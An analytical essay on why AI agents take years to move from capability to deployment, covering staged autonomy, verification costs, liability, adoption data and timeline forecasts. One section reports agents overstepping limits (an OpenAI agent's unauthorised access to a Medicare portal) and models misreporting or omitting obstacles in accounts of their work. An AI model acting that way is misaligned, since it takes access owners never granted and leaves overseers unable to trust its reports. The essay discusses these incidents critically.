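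4. *Limited actions.* The agent posts ordinary entries and pays regular suppliers up to a fixed sum without asking. Somebody checks a sample afterwards. An attempt to exceed the limits counts against the agent even if the bank blocks it.
5. *Wider autonomy.* The agent runs the month, and a person looks at unusual items and a random sample. The checking never stops completely, but firms audit human bookkeepers too.

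The fourth stage should begin with actions that are easy to undo. A second ledger entry can correct a wrong one, but money sent to a fraudster may be unrecoverable. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI gives developers similar advice. Its suggested instructions tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should ask when it is blocked, when the task changes substantially or when the user has to make a decision, and check in before doing anything irreversible.

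A simple rule shows how much evidence a stage requires. If an agent makes each entry wrongly with probability *e*, its chance of getting *n* entries in a row right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* = 3/*e*. So after 300 entries without a mistake, the owner can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. The same confidence that it is below 0.1% requires 3,000 entries without a mistake. If the firm handles 150 bills a month (an invented figure), the first standard takes two months to meet and the second takes twenty.

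The rule depends on future bills resembling past ones, so it helps little with a fraud that happens once in five years. A vendor with thousands of customers can gather the evidence much faster, though a record of good work for dentists is weaker evidence of how well the work would go for a building firm.

Twenty months is also a long time in AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks later. The newer model writes more briefly and may wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear, and OpenAI suggests that developers revisit their old instructions. A firm that switched to every new model would have to repeat much of its testing each time. It could keep the old model, but only while the vendor offers it.

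### When does delegating save time?

While a person still checks everything, an agent saves time only if checking is quick enough. Suppose a person would need *H* hours to do a piece of work. Checking the agent's version takes *V* hours, and the version is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the person does the work again from the beginning. Delegating then takes *V* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average, which is less than *H* when

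*V* < *pH*

If the work takes a person 10 hours and the agent is right 80% of the time, checking must take less than 8 hours to save time. With 2 hours of checking, the average total is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 hours, a saving of 6. With the same checking time, an agent that is right only 30% of the time would still save an hour. *V* should also include the time spent writing instructions. The formula slightly underestimates the time saved, because people can often repair a bad draft instead of starting again.

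Checking can still take too long. In *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed people who use AI in software companies. Two of them described difficult or specialised tasks for which it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to go through the AI's code line by line and debug it.

The formula also assumes that the checker catches every error. Suppose she catches only a fraction *d* of the wrong results, and that each one she misses costs the equivalent of *L* hours. Delegating now pays when

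*V* < *H* − (1 − *p*)[*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

With the same 10 hours and 80%, and a checker who catches nine errors out of ten, the right-hand side is 8.2 − 0.02*L*:

| Cost of a missed error | Longest checking time that still pays |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 100 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 300 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 410 hours or more | None |

These figures are biased against the agent if people make damaging mistakes too. In this example, 2% of the agent's results are wrong and the checker misses them. If a person working alone also made an undetected mistake 2% of the time, the harm from the two sets of mistakes would nearly cancel out, and the limit would go back to about 8 hours. A firm therefore needs to know how many more errors would go undetected than do now, and few firms have counted their present ones.

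Checkers may also get worse as agents get better. Someone who has approved two hundred correct entries in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) classified 8,589 ways that agents might cause harm at work. The loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent accounted for 21.3%, second to agents' mistakes at 30.6%. A language model invented nearly all of these scenarios, so the percentages don't measure how often these harms occur. However, workers in ten job roles found a sample of the scenarios plausible.

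### Why a legal opinion is slow to check

With a formal proof, *V* is small and *d* is close to 1, because a computer does nearly all the checking.

Suppose a client asks a lawyer whether she can withdraw from a contract, and an AI drafts the opinion. The lawyer can quickly confirm that each cited case exists, but reading the cases to see whether they support the argument takes longer. Omissions are even harder to check, because being sure that the draft hasn't missed a recent ruling means redoing much of the research. If the opinion would take 10 hours to write and 8 to check, an AI that is right 95% of the time saves an hour and a half on average, assuming the lawyer rewrites the wrong drafts from scratch. An error that the lawyer misses might also cost the client the value of the contract, and nobody may notice it until a dispute years later.

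Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives a submission zero on its main measure if it contains even one material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Twice a low rate can still be low, so a law firm would need the pass rate itself to work out whether delegating is worthwhile.

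Checking takes much less time if the agent reports its own difficulties. If it notes that it couldn't open one of the contract's annexes, the lawyer knows where to look. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". So a new model can be right more often and still take longer to check.

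### The verification gap in twelve companies

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and recorded the most advanced use of AI in each company's regular work. Seven companies used assistants, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one used several agents that passed work to each other. Nobody reported an agent completing a whole stage of software development alone.

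At four of the companies, people had built or tried more than they would put into regular use. One of them, which works under safety regulations, had agents that broke possible malfunctions into parts, rated how severe each was and produced a table of requirements. A human did only the final evaluation, to avoid biasing the earlier steps. The company needed documented limits on the tool's behaviour to use it in safety work, but could not get them for a system that may answer the same question differently each time.

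The researchers call the problem a *capability–deployment verification gap* and attribute it to two causes. First, agents lack information that the developers have, which may be scattered across departments, too large for the agent to use at once, or written in a company's own programming language. Second, tests can catch particular faults in code but can't establish that it does what people intended, and no automatic method can do this on a large scale. The causes reinforce each other because an automatic checker would need the same information the agent lacks.

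This helps explain why companies use agents most for code, where tests can check some of the work. One company's code-review agents reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. Requirements and system design have fewer automatic checks, so people do more of the checking. Even for code, one company under safety regulations required two people for each review.

The study is small and relies on what participants said. Eight of the companies reported no experiments beyond their regular use, so the gap was clearly visible in only four. The researchers also didn't measure how accurate the experimental systems were. Some may have failed too often to be worth using even if checking their output took little effort, in which case verification was only part of the problem.

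### Agents that exceeded their permission

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI called the incident unintentional and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The task was ordinary office research, and a human researcher who reached a restricted page would normally have asked for permission or done without the data.

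A log of an agent's actions is useful only if somebody reads it in time. OpenAI noticed the breach in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour, and reported it on 10 September by emailing a government agency's general address, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

In late September, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over similar concerns. It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also misreported what it had done. A bookkeeping agent with these faults could make an unapproved payment and then misreport it, so the owner might not find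 out.

OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra in stages in September. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that selected business customers got it first and paying users got it in the days after. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. This resembles the bookkeeper's staged rollout, except that OpenAI expanded who could use the model as well as what it would do for them.

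The restrictions show how an increase in ability can delay deployment. An agent that is better at getting into computer systems can do more damage when it oversteps, so a sensible owner will want more evidence before giving it access. OpenAI reports progress on overstepping. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is still too many if a single incident can empty a bank account.

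OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and tightened access again. Zvi quotes its plan to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

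### Who is responsible?

An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A building firm that lets an agent send invoices should expect its customers to hold the firm responsible for them.

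It is less clear when the developer should also be liable. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company is unlikely to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

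In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator that can impose large penalties. It will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. The government expects to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. Disclosure was voluntary at the time.

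Some professions also require a licence. A lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court vouches that it rests on a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it even if AI wrote every word, and has to take as much time checking it as a careful lawyer would.

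In accounting, the need for a licence depends on the job. An American bookkeeper doesn't need one, so no licensing rule keeps an AI from doing that work. Only a licensed accountant can sign an audit opinion, which tells banks and investors whether they can rely on a company's accounts. Even if an AI did all the analysis in an audit, an accountant would still have to sign the opinion.

Vendors could take over some of the risk by promising to pay for their agents' mistakes. A missed error would then cost the customer less, and delegating would be worthwhile more often. A vendor would have to charge for this guarantee and would need to know its agent's error rate to set the price. Its willingness to offer the guarantee would be better evidence of reliability than a press release.

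### Are these limits merely social?

One might object that permissions, licences and liability are not about what AI can do, because people invented them and a parliament could change the rules without changing the model. On this view, an AI that does the work correctly has all the ability the job requires, even if nobody allows it to do that job.

The objection is right about the signature on an audit opinion, because the law would require a human to sign even if the AI never made a mistake. It is much weaker for most of the other limits. Even if every bank gave agents full access, a building firm that used a model like GPT-6.1 Astra would be less safe than one with an ordinary bookkeeper, because the model might act without asking and then misreport what it had done. Part of a bookkeeper's job is to guard the firm's money and stay within what the owner has approved, so a system that can't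 do this reliably can't yet do the job.

Developers also have to train this behaviour, as they do other skills. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making it more persistent and keeping it from acting without permission. Even if the model was able to stop and ask, an employer needs a model that actually does so.

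An agent might also be trustworthy before anyone has shown that it is. The owner would then be right to withhold access, even if the agent had every ability and trait the job required and no law prohibited its use. Employers accept human bookkeepers on less evidence, partly because references and the threat of prison give them some assurance. Without that assurance, an agent needs a better record, but it is also easier to test. A firm can put it in the same tempting situation a thousand times before giving it a login, although the agent may behave differently when nothing suggests that it is being tested.

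These constraints barely hinder AI in proving theorems, which requires no bank login or licence. They would matter more if a university wanted AI to take over the rest of a professor's job. The system would need access to students' marks and colleagues' unpublished papers, and someone would have to take responsibility if it wrongly failed a student.

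## Why organisations take years to put a working technology to use

A firm can give an AI agent its own login, a spending limit and a supervisor but still gain little from it, because the rest of the work is arranged around people. Factory owners had the same problem with electric motors, which worked in the 1880s but didn't transform manufacturing until the 1920s.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

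In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, every shaft turned all day no matter how few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or even the whole factory.

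Manufacturers probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but it changed nothing on the factory floor.

Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor. A factory without overhead shafts could be a light, single-storey building, with the machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, credit these layouts with much of the gain, beyond any saving in energy.

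Factories took decades to switch to electric power. The economist Paul David made this example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about his work, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900. Their share passed 50% by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929. According to figures that Devine reproduces, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% over the next ten years.

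David and Wright attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked. An owner would have had to scrap a sound building and a paid-for steam engine to get the full benefit of electricity, and doing so was rarely profitable. Many firms got that benefit only when they built new plants in the 1920s.

Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914. The United States ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to other prices, which gave factory owners more reason to save labour. The history is therefore better evidence that reorganisation matters than of how long it has to take, especially for offices, which can replace their procedures without putting up new buildings.

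A building firm that gives an AI agent access to its bookkeeper's inbox and changes nothing else is doing what the Taftville mill did. The agent still won't get the site manager's paper delivery notes until Friday. To gain more, the firm might ask suppliers for electronic bills, have site managers record deliveries on their phones, and close the books daily instead of monthly.

### The productivity J-curve

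Reorganisation costs money before it earns any. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics miss much of what firms get in return. Economists usually estimate productivity growth as the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

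Statisticians count machines and buildings as capital but mostly leave out new procedures, trained staff and cleaned-up data, even though firms pay for these and benefit from them for years.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90 while labour stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm has also produced a better way of working, which may be worth more than the ten lost units, but productivity statistics don't count it. If output rises to 115 the next year, measured productivity rises by 28%. This overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the previous year's uncounted investment.

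The *productivity J-curve* is the path of this measurement error over time. The error falls below zero while firms are making heavy uncounted investments, then rises above zero when those investments produce returns. It disappears once the uncounted investment settles into a steady pattern, even if firms keep investing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the missing investment. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million (invented figures), the other $2 million may be the value of the training and new procedures that came with them. In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) conclude that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after adjusting for such investments related to computer hardware and software. Share prices also rise when investors expect monopoly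 profits or are too optimistic, so the estimate is less exact than it looks.

Managers can use the J-curve as an excuse. A firm whose productivity falls after it adopts AI may be investing in a better way of working, or it may have bought something useless, and the fall looks the same in both cases. Managers who attribute the fall to the J-curve should be able to show what their staff are building and how many hours it takes.

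### Missing context, guarded data and new competitors

Much of an office's knowledge is in old mailboxes, separate databases and people's heads. Gwern's *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, an essay from the time of Claude 3.5, shows how a capable model can be nearly useless without access to such knowledge. Gwern spent an hour or two writing a short piece about why cats bite people who stroke them. He thought the models of the time could probably have written it if they had been able to search his clippings, been trained further on his prose, and had tools for editing his website. Without these, their advice contributed less than 5% of a piece he valued at about $100.

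Gwern suggests that people who can't find a use for AI ask whether they could hand a task to a person who worked for free, had no memory of them, and communicated only by email. If they couldn't, he argues, the problem can't be a lack of *artificial* intelligence.

The test is good for finding badly explained work, but it understates the models' limitations. A task can fail the test even though an ordinary employee, who remembers what they learn about the firm, would manage it after three months. In such cases the obstacle is partly the firm's poor records and partly the models' inability to learn on the job, which Patel complains about.

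Gwern also explains that firms have few obvious vacancies for AI because they have divided their work into jobs that suit people. A business that badly needed cheap machine intelligence would have failed before such intelligence existed.

Some employees also have reasons to resist. Gwern mentions departments that defend their data and workers whose careers depend on nobody else reading it. A bookkeeper who writes down everything she knows for an AI agent may be helping to eliminate her own job, so her reluctance would be reasonable. Gwern doesn't measure how common this resistance is.

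Earlier investments make adoption easier. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) examined whether firms that moved to remote work during the pandemic later adopted generative AI faster. Some firms may adopt both simply because they like new technology, so the study used differences in how strongly competing employers had pushed each firm to offer remote work. An increase of ten percentage points in remote hiring in 2021–2022 raised the share of a firm's job advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 percentage points. Companies told investors that remote work had required better data systems, cloud access and security, which they later needed for AI as well. Because the study measured adoption through job advertisements, it covers firms' official plans but not employees' unofficial use of chatbots.

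New firms can avoid some of these problems. An accounting practice founded today could insist that every client use the same software and send every bill electronically, so its agents would handle fewer unusual cases. An established practice would have to persuade its clients to change. Gwern expects many technologies to spread this way, with new organisations slowly replacing old ones that can't adapt.

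### What AI could do, what people can buy and what they use

Researchers who compare occupations may measure what AI could do, what AI products exist, or what people use. *Who Delegates to AI* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) calls these capability, availability and observed exposure. It adds a fourth measure, *delegated exposure*, for tasks that people have built into an AI agent's regular work instead of occasionally asking a chatbot for help.

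To measure delegation, the researchers collected about 888,000 skill files, which are written procedures for AI agents, from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model turned the description of each file, and each of nearly 18,000 tasks in the US government's occupational database, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers calculated how similar each task was to each skill file and averaged the results for each task. They then averaged the tasks in each occupation, giving important tasks more weight. Of the 748 occupations, computer programmers scored highest and oral surgeons lowest.

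They then compared this index with an existing measure of each kind:

| What it is meant to measure | Source of the scores | Rank correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI model's ratings of how suitable tasks are for automation by reinforcement learning | 0.56 |
| Availability | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model with added software could halve the time a task takes | 0.47 |
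| Observed use | Records of how people use Claude | 0.26 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that people build agents where the technology can do the work, and that reorganisation may matter less than economists expect, at least early on. Individuals can write a skill file in plain English without involving their employer's purchasing department.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. People whose employers forbid agents, or whose work is confidential, are unlikely to publish skill files, so the sample leaves out many of the organisations where the obstacles are worst. The researchers acknowledge that the sample over-represents technically skilled early adopters. A published file also doesn't show that anyone uses it or that it works.

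Averaging over every skill file also weakens the index. A thousand files that matched one bookkeeping task perfectly would raise that task's score by only about 0.001, while occupations' scores range from 0.04 to 0.19. The index therefore mostly measures how much a job's description resembles the typical file on GitHub. Its low correlation with observed use is also hard to interpret, because at least half of the occupations have a Claude usage score of about zero, which leaves little variation in use to correlate with the index.

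Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, the better-paid ones score higher on the index, but among those that require a master's degree or more, the better-paid ones score lower. This may be because highly trained professionals do work that is hard to specify in advance, or because they resist its automation. Lee and colleagues can't tell which, but they suggest that if the difference shrinks as agents improve, the difficulty of the work is the more likely explanation.

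In March 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of what language models could theoretically do and what people used Claude for. Models could theoretically do 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but the observed figure was 33%. A task counted towards the observed figure if Claude was doing enough of it at work, with uses where Claude assisted a person given half the weight of fully automated ones.

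The observed figure would reach only about 47% even if people in these jobs used Claude to assist with every task on the theoretical list, so the gap does not mean that two-thirds of the technology is unused. The company also sees only its own customers, and some of the missing work may be done with ChatGPT. The theoretical figure rests on ratings of possible speed-ups that Eloundou and colleagues made in early 2023. Lee and colleagues use nearly the same ratings for availability, but these count software that somebody could plausibly build, so they are a poor guide to which products exist.

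Eloundou and colleagues judged that a language model could by itself speed up the task of authorising drug refills. Anthropic agreed, but had never observed Claude doing it. The company lists legal limits, special software, human checking and the models' own limitations among the likely reasons for such differences. Computer programmers had the highest observed coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers had none. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, so even heavy use was not yet clear evidence that AI had taken over jobs.

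### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes marketing, administration and finance. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the change raised the measured rate from about 10% to 17% with no real surge in use, so a chart that joins the two series shows a false jump in adoption.

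With the new wording, 18% of firms reported using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper. Weighting by employment raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% from December to early May. By July the rate was about 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

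These figures show how many firms have started using AI, and a firm can answer yes if one employee used a chatbot once. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that 57% of firms using AI have it in three or fewer business functions. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI somewhere in the business.

Firms have predicted their own adoption quite well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that use in June matched the plans. A year later, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using it within six months, which was roughly right. The firms that planned to start may not be the ones that did, but large numbers of firms don't seem to be trying to adopt AI and failing to get it into use at all.

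McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The 40% and 37% figures describe different groups, so they don't show that most companies with agents profit from them.

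A J-curve could explain why more companies are scaling agents without more of them reporting profits. Another possible explanation is that agents save employees time without letting the company cut costs or sell more. Profit is also an imprecise measure, since a large company might not notice a saving of a few million dollars in its results, and a respondent who did notice might not know whether AI caused it.

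### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

The common claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's Project NANDA. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

*The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025* reported that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use. Most of the other 95% never ran a pilot, although they are popularly counted as failed pilots. Of the organisations that did pilot such a tool, one in four succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is four out of five.

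Even the corrected figures are rough. A project counted as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and executives at conferences aren't a random sample. The research also took place in the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents on sale now. Still, it suggests that firms found specialised tools harder to put to use than chatbots, as one would expect if the hard part is connecting AI to a company's own systems and procedures.

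### More code, but not many more releases

AI has faced fewer obstacles in programming than in any other occupation, yet even there most of the gain does not reach users. A study by He and co-authors found that the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for others to review) per developer had reached 2.09 times its baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

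A simple calculation shows how both of the last two figures could be true. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else alone, and coding takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, then

increase in releases = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

The result is 1.3 when *s* is about 36%. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. Some of the extra code may be unnecessary.

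Queues can waste even more of the gain. Suppose a team's reviewers can read ten pull requests a day, and its programmers used to submit eight. If the programmers now submit 17, the team can accept at most ten, a gain of 25%, while seven pile up every day. The team could train more reviewers, use AI for some of the reviewing or read less carefully. All three options would change how the team works, and reading less carefully may create more work later than it saves.

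The lack of extra downloads suggests that people have only so much use for new software, and neither reorganising a firm nor producing software faster can change that. A firm that already sells as much as it can might do better to use AI to cut costs, but its gain will then appear as a smaller payroll, not more output.

### Engineers sent to customers

AI companies now send their engineers to work inside customers' businesses. TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* traces the role to the data company Palantir, which sent engineers to government and intelligence agencies in the 2010s. A forward-deployed engineer finds out which tasks are worth automating, connects the model to the customer's data, writes software and stays until the system is in regular use. Much of the job is discovering procedures that nobody documented, such as a manual check that one department added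 years ago.

In May 2026 OpenAI launched a separate deployment company with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms and consulting partners. It also acquired the consultancy Tomoro, which brought about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Anthropic's engineers are working with the financial technology company FIS on an agent for investigating money laundering, and FIS can then offer the agent to many banks.

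If general models could do these jobs without adaptation, customers would have little reason to pay engineers to adapt them. The demand for those engineers is therefore good evidence that the models can't, though its strength depends on the customer. Banks with decades-old systems and strict regulators are among the hardest places to install anything, and their experience may not apply to a twenty-person building firm that uses standard accounting software.

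The engineers' presence also doesn't show whether the problem is the model or the firm. Most of the people TechTarget quotes say the model is rarely the problem, but several of them sell deployment services or software. An engineer who writes code to catch an agent's mistakes is making up for a weak model, but one who reconciles two databases would have had to do much the same for a new human team. Time sheets that separated these kinds of work would be better evidence than the vendors' opinions.

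The supply of engineers is also a bottleneck. If a typical project kept three of them busy for six months (invented figures), 150 engineers could serve 100 customers a year. The FIS arrangement could reach far more customers if the second bank needs much less engineering than the first. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, expects companies to rely less on vendors' engineers as their own staff gain experience and the tools improve. Andrew Jensen, who runs a deployment company, thinks the role may be temporary but the need for it permanent. Tracking how many engineer-hours each new customer requires would show who is right.

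## How long the gap is likely to last

If a vendor's engineers spend fewer hours on each new customer, one part of the capability-to-deployment gap is shrinking. The gap has three parts:

- *Adaptation* is the work of fitting the model to the job.
- *Permission* means access to the firm's systems, along with the reviews, trials and approvals that justify it.
- *Adoption* is the change in the organisation around the agent, up to the point where nobody does the old job any more.

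Forecasts of how long replacement will take range from a day to several decades. Forecasters are often talking about different jobs. Some also count from when AI becomes able to do the work, while others count from today.

### Which parts can overlap

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to do the job of an accountant who matches insurers' payments to patients' bills. The durations below are invented.

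| Work | Part of the gap | Months | Can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the agent to the billing system and write its instructions | Adaptation | 6 | At once |
| Legal and security review | Permission | 5 | At once |
| Trial on old accounts, then with read-only access | Permission | 4 | After connection and review |
| Limited live use, with people checking | Permission | 8 | After the trial |
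| Tidy the records and redesign procedures | Adoption | 9 | At once |
| Move the accountant to other work | Adoption | 6 | After live use and redesign |

These steps would take the hospital 38 months if done one after another. They would take 24 months with as much overlap as possible, because the lawyers can review the plan and the staff can tidy the records while the engineers build. The trial can't start until there is an agent to test, and a sensible manager won't move the accountant until live use has gone well.

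Faster adaptation would save this hospital little time. If the engineers connected the agent in a day, they would still wait five months for the legal and security review, and the total would fall only from 24 months to 23. Halving the period of live use would save four months.

### A day in an AI company, years elsewhere

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the shortest forecast. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue that Habryka moderated, he expected AI to go from being able to do 99% of AI research to actually doing it in about one day, unless people deliberately slowed down. He expected the rest of the economy to take longer because there wouldn't be enough computing power to replace everyone at once, employers wouldn't lay people off immediately, and many jobs are partly physical, so replacing those workers would require building robots.

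One reader called the one-day figure wildly optimistic. The reader thought employment law alone would cause a delay of about six months in most countries, and expected a total delay of a decade, give or take five years, because the people AI would replace would resist. For example, the reader thought existing models could already do nearly all of the document work in conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house to a new owner, yet no firm of solicitors seemed to have replaced its staff with them.

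Another reader defended Kokotajlo by pointing out that AI companies would automate research gradually, so 99% would come at the end of a long process. This makes the forecast more plausible but less informative. If a company deploys each new ability as soon as it arrives, the last step will be short no matter how long the whole process took.

A commenter who worked on consumer and industrial uses of language models, outside the AI labs, gave Ryan Greenblatt a much wider range. The commenter expected "a year or ten" between labs showing that AI is general enough to do most remote work and AI actually doing most of it. On this view, managers will switch only when AI is so much better than the best worker they can afford that they can't find a reason to delay.

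Greenblatt replied that AI might improve very quickly once it could speed up AI research, perhaps going from the level of an excellent software engineer to far beyond human ability within a year or two. The commenter agreed, but still expected the effects to reach other employers slowly. If both are right, a firm that begins a five-year plan to install AI will be installing obsolete systems by the second or third year.

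Ajeya Cotra expected delay because of practical details. In the 2023 dialogue she said that "actually making stuff work is a huge pain", and that products built on language models had only just reached the level she had pictured for 2021. She compared them with self-driving cars, where computer vision had seemed nearly good enough for years but unusual situations kept requiring larger models and much more engineering. Kokotajlo agreed that he had underestimated this and thought it would push his dates back by a few years. But he argued that much of the practical work came from making products for the general public, and that AI companies could use the same abilities internally much sooner.

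Cotra has since joined METR. In 2026 she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that, by the end of the year, agents would still fail half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Agents had already completed well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, though not perfectly. This brings forward the date when AI can do such work, but it is little evidence of how quickly a hospital will use AI, because those projects came with exact specifications.

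### The case for decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median estimate for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years and gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten. Two years earlier, his median for a similar question had been 40 years.

He measures progress by revenue. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. Erdil scales this up to the whole world, allows for the smaller share of such jobs in most other countries, and arrives at about $20 trillion. He then asks when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, would have that much revenue:

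- If its revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would get there in 7 to 8 years.
- If its annualised revenue kept rising by $20 billion a quarter, roughly as it had since early 2023, it would need about 250 years.
- If its growth rate fell by about 30% each time revenue doubled, it would need decades, and Erdil considers this the most plausible of the three.

He cites the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' revenues doubled every year on average in the 1990s, and then their growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom.

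The $20 trillion threshold is based on the assumption that AI will cost as much as the people it replaces. If AI did the work for a tenth of their wages, revenue would only have to reach $2 trillion, which would happen more than three years sooner at one doubling a year. Erdil's assumption that growth will slow also looks weaker now, because Amodei said in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. However, one young company can grow much faster than an industry.

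Erdil's 20-year period starts in 2025 and includes the time researchers will need to build AI that can do the work, so it isn't an estimate of the gap either. He could be right about the date even if firms adopted the finished system within months.

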